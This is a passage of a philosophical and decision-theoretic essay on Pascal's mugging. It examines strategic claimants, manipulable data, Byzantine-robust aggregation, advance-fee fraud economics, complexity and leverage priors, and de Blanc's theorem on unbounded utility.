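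Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent for 1 unit. One is honest and can deliver 5,000 units in return, and the other 999 will deliver nothing. She can't tell them apart, so her credence in each is 1 in 1,000, and the expected return from paying any one of them is 5 units. She pays them all, spends 1,000 units and gets 5,000 back.

Then people hear about her rule. The next year 100,000 claimants arrive, and still only one is honest, so each unit she pays now returns 0.05 on average. If she keeps following the rule, she spends 100,000 units and gets 5,000 back. Her first-year odds were correct for the people who came before her rule was known, so this case is closer to Goodhart's original observation than Bostrom's alley case is.

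Suppose she notices the crowd and cuts her credence to 1 in 100,000. At a price of 1, this raises the threshold c/p from 1,000 to 100,000, so she now refuses anyone who promises 5,000. The claimants respond by promising 200,000. If she uses that figure, she calculates an expected payoff of 2 and pays again. But the honest claimant can still deliver only 5,000, so the expected payoff is actually 0.05.

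| Stage | Claimants | Stated payoff | Value if she believes the figure | True value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule is known | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| After the crowd arrives | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After claimants raise the figure | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 | 0.05 |

In the last row, she turns the honest claimant away if he promises only what he can deliver, so he has to exaggerate like everyone else or leave. If he leaves, paying the others is worth nothing. She might decide to pay only people who promise 5,000, taking a modest figure as a sign of honesty, but then everyone would promise 5,000.

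The number of claimants depends on how much effort it takes to make a claim. Suppose it takes each newcomer 0.2 units. As long as she pays everyone, each newcomer gains 0.8 units. Once there are 5,000 claimants, each payment is worth exactly what she pays, and her gain has fallen from 4,000 units in the first year to zero.

She can do better by paying less often. Suppose she announces that she will pay one claimant in ten, chosen at random, and people believe her. A newcomer would expect 0.1 units for 0.2 units of effort, so he would stay at home. If the original 1,000 still come, she spends 100 units and gets back 500 on average. Her average gain of 400 is much less than she gained in the first year, but far better than losing 95,000.

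Once those 1,000 people are in front of her, each claim is again worth 5, and she would like to pay them all. But if newcomers expect her to give in, they will come after all.

### Responding less on purpose

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this temptation in a more general model. A decision-maker, whom they call the designer, wants to match her response to some hidden quality of each agent. A search engine, for example, tries to rank websites by relevance, but it has to rely on text and metadata that the sites' owners can doctor. Agents differ in their natural action η, which is the data they would supply if they had no reason to cheat, and in their gaming ability γ. If the designer puts a weight of β on the data, each agent supplies

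x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. With β at zero nobody bothers to cheat, and x is simply η. As β rises, x depends more on who is good at cheating. The designer's response is βx plus a constant, and she wants to minimise its average squared distance from η.

In their main numerical example, m is 1 and the two traits are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A naive designer studies data from before the agents had any reason to cheat, finds that x predicts η perfectly, and sets β to 1. The agents then start to cheat. She re-estimates the relationship and adjusts her rule, the agents adjust again, and this continues until the rule is the best response to the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point, and in this example it occurs when β is about 0.68.

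Frankel and Kartik prove that a designer who can commit herself in advance should go lower than the fixed point. The best weight in the example is about 0.59. Their formula divides the designer's loss into a part that arises because the data have become less informative and a part that arises because she doesn't make the best use of the data she gets:

| Rule | Weight on the data | Loss from worse data | Loss from imperfect use | Total loss |
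|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best with commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the fixed point, the loss from imperfect use of the data is zero, its minimum. A slight cut in the weight therefore adds almost nothing to that loss, while it reduces cheating and improves the data straight away. The naive rule does no better here than ignoring the data.

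At a weight of 0.59, the data are good enough that the designer would prefer a weight of 0.74. She has to keep it at 0.59, because the data are that good only while agents expect her to. The woman facing 1,000 claimants is in the same position.

Commitment helps her only a little in this example, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can help much more when quality and gaming ability are strongly negatively correlated. In some such cases, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfect. Such a correlation is likely among muggers, who exaggerate most when they have nothing to deliver.

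The designer's best response can be stronger than a naive designer's. Suppose the worst agents cheat so much more than the best that cheating halves every gap between them. The designer can then recover the true gaps by doubling the ones she sees, which means using a weight of 2. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight lies below the fixed point, but in cases like this the fixed point can be well above 1.

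The mugging is an extreme case of their model. As manipulation becomes easier without limit, the best weight on the data falls to zero, and few things are easier to manipulate than a mugger's promise. The designer in their model keeps some weight on the data because cheating takes effort and x still partly reflects η, but a mugger's stated payoff has no such connection to what he can deliver.

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules. The information loss in their main model also depends on people differing in their ability to game the data, because if everyone inflated it by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount. They add that a single bank in a competitive market would put itself at a disadvantage by underusing credit data. Pascal has a similar problem if muggers pick their victims at random, because his private resolution to be less responsive doesn't reduce the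 number of muggers. He benefits only if muggers can tell him apart from other people, or if enough other people make the same resolution.

### One bad entry in an average

One extreme entry can decide a mean, much as one claimed payoff decides Pascal's sum. If nine people guess that an ox weighs 500 kilograms and a tenth says 5 million, the mean guess is 500,450. The tenth person can move the mean to any figure he likes by changing his guess, but the median stays at 500.

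Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this for every linear way of combining reports. They studied machine learning spread across many computers, where each computer proposes an adjustment to a model and a central server typically averages the proposals. A computer is "Byzantine" if it may report anything, including something designed to do damage.

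Let the server multiply each report Vᵢ by a fixed, non-zero weight λᵢ and add the results. Suppose that an adversary controls the last report and wants the total to be U. He submits

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

and the total comes to U. A small weight doesn't protect the server. If the adversary's weight is one in a million and the other terms add up to 7, he can bring the total to 100 by reporting 93 million.

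An expected value is also a weighted sum, with credences as the weights and payoffs as the reports. The mugger uses the same method as the adversary, dividing the amount he needs by the weight Pascal gives him. His job is easier because he only has to make the sum large enough, so he doesn't need to know the other terms exactly.

The parallel does not extend to the weights, however. Blanchard and colleagues fix the weights before the reports arrive, while an agent can let her credence depend on the payoff that someone states. Her rule is then no longer linear in N. Their lemma applies to Pascal only because he gave every possible promise the same credence.

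Another difference is that Blanchard's computers all estimate the same quantity, so a wildly different report is a sign that something has gone wrong. The terms of an expected value describe different outcomes, so they can differ widely without any of them being wrong. A homeowner who judged the coming year by its median outcome would never buy insurance, because in that outcome her house doesn't burn down.

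Robust statistics also tend to need enough honest reporters. Blanchard and colleagues note that a median stays within the range of the honest values as long as most reporters are honest, but only one of the 100,000 claimants was. Some rules that look robust fail against far fewer adversaries. For instance, a server could choose the report with the smallest total squared distance from all the others. Two adversaries can defeat this rule if one submits a remote report that shifts the average and the other submits the new average, which the server then selects.

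### Fraudsters who prefer to sound absurd

Many advance-fee frauds begin with an email from a stranger who says he has a fortune stuck in Nigeria and needs help, and eventually money, to release it. Almost everyone has heard of these emails, so it seems odd that the senders still say they are from Nigeria. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, a 2012 paper by Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the unconvincing story helps them.

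As StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains, the fraudster's main cost is dealing with people who answer the first email, some of whom later realise what is going on and drop out. Suppose he writes to a million people, of whom 100 would eventually send him $2,000, and that it costs him $30 to correspond with each person who replies. A believable story might bring 10,000 replies, including 90 of the 100. He would then earn $180,000 and spend $300,000. An absurd story might bring only 300 replies, including 60 of the 100, so that he would earn $120,000 and spend $9,000. (The figures are invented, but the mechanism is Herley's.)

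Herley treats a fraudster's choice of whom to pursue as a classification problem, in which people who reply but never pay are false positives. These errors matter more when victims are rarer, and he finds that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number an attacker finds a thousandfold. An email that only the most gullible people answer gets victims to select themselves, so a larger share of those who reply will pay.

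The word "gullible" is open to objection. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, cites research indicating that the victims have mainly been well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. This doesn't weaken the model much, since it requires only that people who answer an absurd email are more likely to pay than people who answer a believable one, whatever their education.

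In the cheap-talk model, the listener learns nothing about the claimant from what he says, but Herley argues that the claimant can learn a good deal about the listener from how she responds. Most people would laugh and walk away from a mugger who claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, and he would lose only a few seconds. Pascal stays, offers a probability, and confirms that his utility has no upper limit, which shows the mugger that Pascal is worth the trouble.

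A liar might invent a ridiculous story to find the rare person who multiplies tiny probabilities by huge payoffs. The story's absurdity is therefore no reason to believe the claimant and pay.

### Charities and the reward for bold figures

The same incentives can apply to claimants who aren't criminals. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised donors who make a rough estimate of the good each charity does per dollar and give to whichever has the highest figure. Such a donor would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if he had made a wild guess that the same $1,000 could save two lives through medical research.

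One of Karnofsky's objections is that donors who rank charities by estimated value neither reward openness nor penalise secrecy. If most donors gave this way, charities would do best to announce that they were working on the programmes with the highest estimates and withhold any details that might show they were achieving less.

An exchange that Karnofsky quotes shows how little a charity might lose by withholding information. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective giving, defended a charity called Deworm the World. About 74% of its spending went on helping to run and expand deworming programmes, and the rest went on advocacy, which was harder to assess. Crouch assumed for the sake of argument that the advocacy achieved nothing. This raised the estimated cost of a year of healthy life from $3.40 to about $4.60, which was still excellent, so he concluded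 that a donor could recommend the charity without answering the questions about advocacy.

Crouch meant this as a concession to sceptics, and the arithmetic is fair. But if donors routinely did this, a charity could leave a quarter of its budget unexplained and make up for it by raising its headline estimate by 35%, which is easy when nobody checks the estimate.

A charity can produce an enormous figure without saying anything false. Another post from GiveWell describes a hypothetical charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, on the condition that all the others give too. It can tell each donor that their dollar has a leverage of 50 million to 1. If each donor takes credit for the full $50 million, together they take credit for $2.5 quadrillion.

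Karnofsky also says that these donors would find it hard to justify a costly investigation of the option that looks best. This seems too strong as a criticism of expected value in general, because a careful maximiser would pay to investigate whenever she expected the result to improve her choice by more than the investigation costs. The criticism does apply to the donors he describes, who treat the first estimate as final. His remedy is to adjust every estimate towards a prior, adjusting rougher estimates more.

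Unlike the mugger, a charity can usually offer evidence that an outsider could check, such as accounts, site visits or records of who received what. If donors marked down every charity that withheld this evidence, the best charities would publish it to avoid being taken for average, and the next best would soon have the same reason to publish. A donor who looks only at the estimate gives up this advantage, because a charity can then rely on cheap talk instead of disclosing evidence that can be verified.

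### How many liars would it take?

An agent who reasons strategically has good reasons to lower p. But she is protected only if N × p(N) is low, which also depends on what honest claimants can deliver.

In the example with 100,000 claimants, paying was worth only 0.05 because the honest one could deliver at most 5,000 units. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he can deliver 100 billion billion units. His expected delivery is then about 100 billion units, and paying any one of the 100,000 claimants is worth about a million, so the agent still pays even though it has counted the liars correctly.

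The problem would go away if enough liars made whichever claims get paid, because they would lower the agent's credence in those claims until paying was no longer worth the price. If one honest claimant can deliver N units at a price of c, this happens when the number of people promising N reaches N/c. At a price of 1, a promise of 5,000 units would have to come from 5,000 people. The promise in Bostrom's dialogue, 1,000 quadrillion happy days at a price of one happy day, would have to come from 1,000 quadrillion people, more than 100 million for every person alive.

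No such crowd will form, and a larger promise doesn't in itself attract more liars, because a successful liar gets the same 10 livres whatever he promised.

Pascal might reply that he doesn't expect to find even one honest claimant at that size. Let h(N) be the number of honest claimants he expects among those who state N, and let T be the largest crowd that could ever gather. Even if the whole crowd stated N, the product would stay at or below the price only if

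h(N) × N ≤ c × T.

If no honest claimant can deliver more than some fixed amount, a large enough crowd of liars will always keep the true value of paying below the price. If there is no such ceiling, h(N) must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/N, because T doesn't grow with N. p(N) had to meet the same condition before we considered the claimant's motives. With more liars, a higher h(N) can meet this condition, but Pascal can't learn from the liars' behaviour how quickly honest benefactors become rarer as the promised benefit grows.

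## Should belief fall as fast as the claim rises?

Pascal can't infer from the behaviour of liars how quickly honest benefactors become rarer as N grows, so he has to rely on his prior. He needs a prior under which N × p(N) never exceeds the price c, however large N gets, and a reason to hold that prior other than wanting to keep his wallet.

### Priors that penalise complexity

The complexity prior of Yudkowsky's machine is the obvious candidate for making belief fall as fast as the claim rises. Under it, a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. For most numbers, this penalty is large enough. A hundred-digit number with no pattern takes about 332 bits to write down, because 2^332 is about 10^100. Stating such a number makes a claimant's story about 10^100 times less probable, so he gains nothing by it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pascal’s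 Mugging as an epistemic problem* goes further and claims that Occam's razor already gives any statement about a number N a probability of at most 1/N.

That holds for nearly all large numbers, but a mugger can pick an exception. A googol has a hundred zeros but can be written in six characters, as 10^100.

Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* and asked how large a promised payoff must be to outweigh the penalty for a claim's complexity. He thinks Bostrom's 10^18 happy days are too few. Sixty bits of added complexity would offset them, and he is willing to give a random stranger less than 1 chance in 10^18 of being a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as a simulation. Even a googol lives, which about 332 bits would offset, might not be enough. The phrase "Matrix Lord" is short, but a full description would have to include the physics of a higher universe and the mind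 of the person making the offer, which could easily take more bits than that. Thor is a worse explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations for the same reason, since a program that simulated a thinking god would be far longer than one that solved the equations.

This defence fails at a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). For its prior to offset a googolplex lives, the story would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. But if the whole story, number included, takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10^−301, and N × p(N) is about 10^(10^100 − 301).

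The problem also arises when nobody has made an offer. An agent with this prior assigns a tiny probability to worlds in which its slightest action affects 3^^4 people. Those worlds dominate its expected-value calculation until it considers the even less probable worlds with 3^^5 people, and so on without end. Yudkowsky regrets that the story of the man in the alley in his original post obscured this general problem.

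### De Blanc's theorem

The theorem by de Blanc from 2007 makes this precise. His agent feeds numbers into an unknown environment, gets numbers back, and values what it gets. It has tried finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of a new one. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive credence to every computable function that fits its data.
- Those credences have a computable floor. Given a program's position in a list of all programs, some procedure returns a positive number no larger than the agent's credence in that program.
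- Utility has no ceiling, and its size always equals or exceeds that of some computable function that also has no ceiling.

Under these assumptions, the sum for the expected utility of the new input doesn't converge. Bounded utilities always give convergent sums, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities for such an agent if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on the new input. No computer can calculate B, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that produces this largest output, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers a payoff, good or bad, of at least B(n). The agent's credence in this hypothesis has a computable lower bound, so 1 divided by that bound is also computable, and B(n)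 exceeds it infinitely often. Each time, credence times payoff has a size of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

The same result holds for figures other than 1, because multiplying a computable function by a constant leaves it computable. B(n) therefore also overtakes 1,000 times the inverse of the floor, for example, and the agent breaks the condition on N × p(N) at every price.

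*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded above in a way that a computer can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the agent has no expected utilities to compare. De Blanc acknowledges one questionable assumption, that the agent values only its own stream of perceptions. He likens such an agent to a man who cares about his perception of his family instead of his family.

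De Blanc suggests several possible remedies. The agent could value something other than its perceptions. The theorem would then no longer apply, but expected utility still might not converge. The agent could also consider fewer environments or have an uncomputable utility function, and de Blanc gives an example of such a function that is unbounded but has finite expected values. He says the simplest remedy may be to bound utility.

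An agent might also avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting the size of the payoff lower its credence, since it then need not have a computable floor, and the theorem applies only to agents that have one. The procedure that computes the floor has to use the program's position in the list alone. It can't run the program first to find the payoff, because some programs never stop and no general method identifies them. So the agent in the theorem commits itself to a minimum credence before it knows what is on offer, as Bostrom's Pascal did.

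### Hearing the promise first

Pascal loses Baumann's number game because he states his credence before he hears the promise. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Baumann concludes that Pascal's credence should fall as the amount promised rises.

*Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point in logical notation. For any credence that Pascal fixes in advance, some payoff is large enough to outweigh it, but the mugger needs a payoff X large enough to outweigh the credence that Pascal has in X itself.

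*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects Baumann's reply. It accepts that Pascal could reasonably doubt larger sums more when the mugger offered livres, since fewer people have that much money. But the same magic would produce a reward of any size, so once the mugger offers magic, Pascal's credence should depend on how likely the man is to have it and not on how much he promises.

A commenter answers the objection with an example about a card trick, but the example does not refute it. Suppose Pascal gives a chance of 1 in 10^30 that the man has magical powers and will keep any promise. If the man then promises an easy card trick, Pascal should expect him to succeed with a probability of about 0.8. The commenter concludes that Pascal can't apply his credence in "any promise" to a particular promise and should revise it when he hears the details. But the man can do a card trick without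 magic, and the chance that he does it by magic is as small as before.

Splitting the credence in two shows where each side is right:

p(N) = q × k(N) + r(N).

Here q is Pascal's credence that the man has unlimited powers, k(N) is the chance that someone with such powers would keep a promise of N, and r(N) is the chance that the payoff arrives by more limited means. Baumann's reply deals with r(N), which covers cases ranging from the card trick to the livres. But to satisfy the condition, q × k(N) must also fall at least as fast as 1/N. If q is above zero, an Operator has to become less trustworthy at least in proportion to the size of his promise, and it is hard to see why he would when all promises are equally easy for him to keep. Pascal may therefore lower his credence after hearing the number, as Baumann allows, but he still needs a reason to lower it far enough.

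Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to name a credence in advance. He offers a function instead. His credence in a promise of x days of bliss is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

That is about one in a billion for a single day, and no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day in expected value. But the mugger's Boss then tells Pascal that whenever the mugger promises x days, 2^x silent colleagues promise the same, and each is at least as likely as the mugger to deliver. For a promise of 100 days, there would be about 10^30 colleagues, and their promises would together be worth about 10^23 days. Pascal gives her story a credence of only 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, but the offer is still worth about 115,000 days.

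Pascal avoids having to pay by replacing x in the denominator with 2^x. The mugger calls this ad hoc, because Pascal was content with the first function until it implied that he should pay, and he would presumably change the second if the Boss turned out to have more impressive powers. Pascal concedes that he has no independent idea of what the function should look like.

Pascal conceded too much about the Boss. A hundred days from each of 10^30 colleagues is a promise of 10^32 days, so she has only stated a larger N, split into parts. If Pascal had applied his reciprocal function to the total at stake, he wouldn't have needed a new one. The mugger's other complaint is harder to answer, because Pascal still has no reason for choosing a reciprocal function.

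### Why few people can control the fate of many

The economist Robin Hanson gave a possible reason in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Other readers had suggested that states of the world in which many people get hurt should have low priors. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have a low correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. A world may well contain an enormous number of people, but it would be strange for their fate to depend on you.

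We can prove this by counting. Suppose a world contains M people, and at most k people have decisive control over any one person's fate. Then there are at most k × M pairs of a controller and someone whose fate she controls. Anyone who controls N fates is the controller in N of those pairs, so at most k × M/N people can have that much control. A person picked at random therefore has at most a k/N chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky allows for ten people who share responsibility for an event and ten decisive events in a life, so k is 100.

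This argument gives the 1/N rate that Pascal needed without relying on his wish to keep his wallet. It assumes that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who exists, and that the people in the payoff belong to the population you might have been drawn from. If the mugger offered to improve the lives of creatures you could never have been, the argument wouldn't require your belief to fall as their number rose. It also doesn't cover infinite worlds, though Yudkowsky suggests that if the problem appears only with infinity, infinity may be the cause.

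The argument also needs adjusting to fit Bostrom's version, because his mugger offers happy days to Pascal alone. One could count days of life instead of people. Of the 1,000 quadrillion days, only one is the day on which Pascal's choice about his wallet decides the rest, so it would be very surprising to be living through that one. Yudkowsky allows for this kind of change, since he says the argument also works for points in a network of causes and effects that contains no people.

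Now let the agent receive some evidence, and let L be how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. As long as the claim remains improbable, the agent's credence is about L × k/N, and the expected payoff is

N × L × k/N = k × L.

The number claimed has cancelled out. With k set to 1 for simplicity, the agent's position looks like this:

| Evidence | L | Credence if N is 10^30 | Credence if N is 10^60 | Expected lives saved, for either N |
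|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the claim | 1 | 10^−30 | 10^−60 | 1 |
| A modest demonstration | 1,000 | 10^−27 | 10^−57 | 1,000 |
| The sky splits open | 1 billion | 10^−21 | 10^−51 | 1 billion |

A claimant who adds thirty zeros gains nothing, while one who produces better evidence gains in exact proportion to its strength.

The first row is still a problem because one expected life for five dollars is a very good bargain. Yudkowsky imagines an agent who haggles for a better one. She asks the mugger to save only a five-hundredth as many people for a penny, which makes her 500 times more confident that he will do it. She still expects to save one life, but now for a penny. The leverage penalty limits N × p(N) to a constant, but an agent will refuse the mugger only if that constant is worth less than the price.

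Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, its expected payoff falls from one life to about 10^−30 of a life, whatever N is. The combination should also make the agent's total expected value converge. With a leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of saving N people adds one life to the total for every N, so the total grows without limit. De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule out convergence here, because it applies only when credences have a computable lower bound. This agent's credences have none, since it can't calculate the leverage penalty on a program without running it to see how many people it contains.

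### Pascal's Muggle

The combined prior tells the agent to ignore a man who offers nothing but words. Yudkowsky's 2013 post is mainly about what happens when the man offers more. (A Muggle, in the Harry Potter books, is a person without magic, and usually one who fails to notice any.)

A shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because your prior for having that much influence is one in a googolplex. His clothes turn into black robes. A gap opens in the sky and shows him at a console, and people in the next street scream. You still refuse. He offers to rearrange the planets and let the observatories confirm it, but you explain that even that wouldn't be enough evidence.

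If someone claims to be a Matrix Lord who will save a googolplex people, and your prior for this is one in a googolplex, then reaching even odds takes evidence that is a googolplex times more probable if he is telling the truth. That is about 3.3 × 10^100 bits. Yudkowsky assumes that the senses deliver about a megabit per second, and he puts the greatest likelihood ratio that a century of this could yield at 10^(10^26). That is about 3.3 × 10^26 bits, too few by a factor of about 10^74. Long before the evidence became strong enough, it would be more probable that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false memory of the encounter. You could come to believe that he is a Matrix Lord, but a prior of one in a googolplex is in practice the same as zero, so you could not come to believe that he will save a googolplex people.

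In the next scene, a colleague at a physics institute has found simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy. You notice that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent all those lives by destroying civilisation, so you could affect a googolplex people if the equations are true. You therefore tell her that the equations must be false.

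I think this is the most damaging objection to the penalty, because it involves no mugger and the evidence is the best kind science has.

Strictly, the penalty applies to the equations and her place at the start of history taken together. She could therefore accept the equations and conclude that she is probably a simulation or a hallucination with false memories of Earth, but few physicists would consider that better than rejecting the equations.

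A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which says that for any given state of knowledge, probability times utility must have an upper limit across all events. Another points out that a mugger changes the state of knowledge each time he states a number, so he can raise the limit by talking. The first commenter considers a single limit for all states of knowledge, but then the agent could never believe in a large enough good, even if it were real. The condition on N × p(N) should therefore hold when the agent has heard only words, but strong enough evidence should be able to break it.

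### 226 bits

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the penalty does little harm at the scale of the universe we can see. He supposes, very roughly, that the reachable galaxies could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived on Earth. The leverage penalty gives a prior of about 10^−68 for being one of those humans. Only about 226 bits of evidence are needed to overcome that prior, since 2^226 is about 10^68.

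The bits must come from evidence that is 10^68 times more probable for an early human than for a random inhabitant of this history. If we take the picture at face value, ordinary experience qualifies, because only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries contain anyone who observes that they have a human body on Earth. Nearly all the improbability lies in being an early human at all, so someone who thinks she is among the 10,000 people who will do most to protect that future needs only about 23 more bits.

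The picture might be wrong, because our descendants might run 10^20 simulations of each early human life. Most people with your experiences would then be in a simulation and have much less influence. But Yudkowsky says you can accept the penalty without believing this, as long as your experiences are as rare as the influence you think you have. They can be that rare at 10^80 but not at 3^^^3, where people who hallucinate the same scene by chance would vastly outnumber anyone who really had power over that many lives.

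This rescues ordinary cosmology and leaves the googolplex equations where they were.

The same arithmetic gives the agent in the alley a more sensible response. When the sky opens, she judges the sight at least a billion times more probable if the man is telling the truth than if he is lying. Her credence rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3, which raises the expected payoff to a billion lives, so she hands over the five dollars. She would do the same if he had said 3^^^4. But she also tells him that he is almost certainly lying, and Yudkowsky finds it unsettling that someone could see a hole in the sky, pay, and still say so.

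He himself would doubt the prior. An agent with well-calibrated priors should almost never give some notable event a chance of 10^−100 and then see evidence of ten billion to one in its favour. If that happens, it is probably because the evidence is weaker than it looks or the prior was a mistake, so he would reconsider both.

The mugger replies that if you would take him seriously after seeing the portal, and the portal can't be stronger evidence than 10^(10^26) to 1, then your credence today must already be at least about 1 in 10^(10^26). Multiplied by 3^^^3, he says, that is enough to justify paying him now. Yudkowsky refuses and admits that he is being logically incoherent. He argues that a mind with limited computing power doesn't know everything its own assumptions imply, and that real evidence can reveal an error in them in a way that an imagined portal can't. This is a reasonable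 description of how people think, but it isn't yet a rule that one could write down for a machine. Yudkowsky calls his own proposal weak and the problem "wide-open".

### The dogmatic prior

An agent could also skip the counting argument and start with a prior that falls in proportion as the payoff rises, with a credence of zero for infinite payoffs. Critics call this dogmatic. They say an agent should work out what the world is like before deciding what to do, and that disbelieving a claim because believing it would require a large sacrifice is motivated reasoning. The credence of zero also violates regularity, the principle that only impossibilities should get a credence of zero.

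Defenders compare the dogmatic prior to Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally probable at the start, heads and tails are still equally likely on the next toss, because the two sequences that remain possible began with the same probability. We can learn from the first 99 tosses only if we assume in advance that simple patterns are more probable. Experience can't justify this assumption without circularity, because we need the assumption to learn from experience. We accept it because we couldn't get by without it, and defenders say the same is true of scepticism about enormous payoffs.

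The comparison shows that everyone needs some unsupported assumption, but not that everyone needs this one. A person could favour simple hypotheses in general, make an exception for one elaborate story she likes, and still learn perfectly well from coin tosses, so we can't rule out her prior on the grounds that it isn't useful.

Another defence starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's account of credence, in which being more confident of A than of B means preferring a prize that depends on A to the same prize depending on B. If credences only describe choices, choosing a prior for its effect on choices is less suspicious. But then Pascal can't cite his low credence as his reason for keeping his wallet, because the credence only describes that decision.

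The dogmatic prior has attractive results in practice. It allows some long shots, such as voting. A voter in a close election might have about a 1 in N chance of deciding an outcome that matters to N people, so her expected effect stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, and it can easily be worth a walk to the polling station. But the prior blocks the argument that because you can't rule something out, you must give it a credence large enough to matter.

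Lowering belief as the claimed payoff rises doesn't help when the probability is known. In the audited lottery for 1,000 quadrillion happy days, an agent with this prior needs about 60 bits of evidence that the prize is real. If the engineers and the auditor provide that evidence, the agent buys the ticket.

### Other muggers

The replies so far depend on making Pascal's credence small. Hiller and Hasan would instead offset the mugger's promise with an equally large possible payoff for refusing. In their story, a stranger asks what would happen if Pascal kept his wallet. One of the mugger's friends might then give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. This is outlandish, but Pascal has agreed not to give zero credence to anything possible. The argument adapts an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods.

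Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility without mentioning its counterparts. For each wonderful but unlikely result of paying, they say, refusing has an equally likely result with the same reward, so Pascal can ignore both. They don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A car trip is slightly more likely to harm the climate than to help it, and a man who steps away from a mugger is less likely to be knocked out. Neither risk has an equally likely counterpart on the other side, so both still count.

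Let a be the probability of receiving N if Pascal pays, and b the probability of receiving it if he refuses. Then p in the threshold c/p is a − b. In Bostrom's story N is 10^18 and c is 1, so Pascal can keep his wallet if a exceeds b by no more than 10^−18. Since a is about 10^−16, b has to be within 1% of a. A match that close is not absurd, because Pascal is only guessing about the Seventh Dimension. If the offer were a googolplex days, a and b would have to match to about a googol decimal places.

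Yudkowsky denies that the probability of being rewarded for paying could exactly equal the probability of being rewarded for refusing. Even if the two started out equal, the mugger has now said that he will reward payment, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a being who rewards refusal were exactly as likely to say that. The calculation then multiplies any difference, however slight, by N.

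Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's request makes it less likely that he has the powers he claims, since a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet. This is a good reason to lower both a and b, but it doesn't make them equal. Among the few beings who have the powers and want wallets anyway, those who promise to reward payment may still do so slightly more often than they reward refusal.

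The stranger concedes that some of these possibilities may objectively be more probable than others, but says that Pascal has no reason, from his own position, to favour either side. But having no reason to think that a is larger than b is different from having a reason to think that they are equal. If Pascal knows only that the difference is close to zero, then multiplying it by a googolplex could make the value of paying hugely positive or hugely negative. He then can't tell whether to pay, so he doesn't have the reason to refuse that he was hoping for.

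A further difficulty is that agents like de Blanc's have undefined expected utilities, so they can't subtract the total for refusing from the total for paying. They would have to cancel the matching possibilities before adding anything up, which requires a rule that isn't part of the classical theory Hiller and Hasan want to preserve.

An agent with a leverage penalty can tolerate some imbalance. Before any evidence comes in, a and b are each at most k/N, so the difference between them is worth at most k lives, and the complexity penalty reduces that further. Without such a prior, the agent needs possibilities it can't list to match exactly.

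## Can an agent protect itself by correcting for its own errors?

A leverage penalty makes an agent doubt the claimant, but an agent can also doubt its own calculation. If it knows how its estimates tend to go wrong, it can correct each one before acting on it. A calculated gain of 100 utils may then shrink to less than the value of a wallet.

### The highest estimate

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine a choice between three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but she picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, so she can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 100 such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.5.

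The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. In a correction to their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 (originally 0.22) when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

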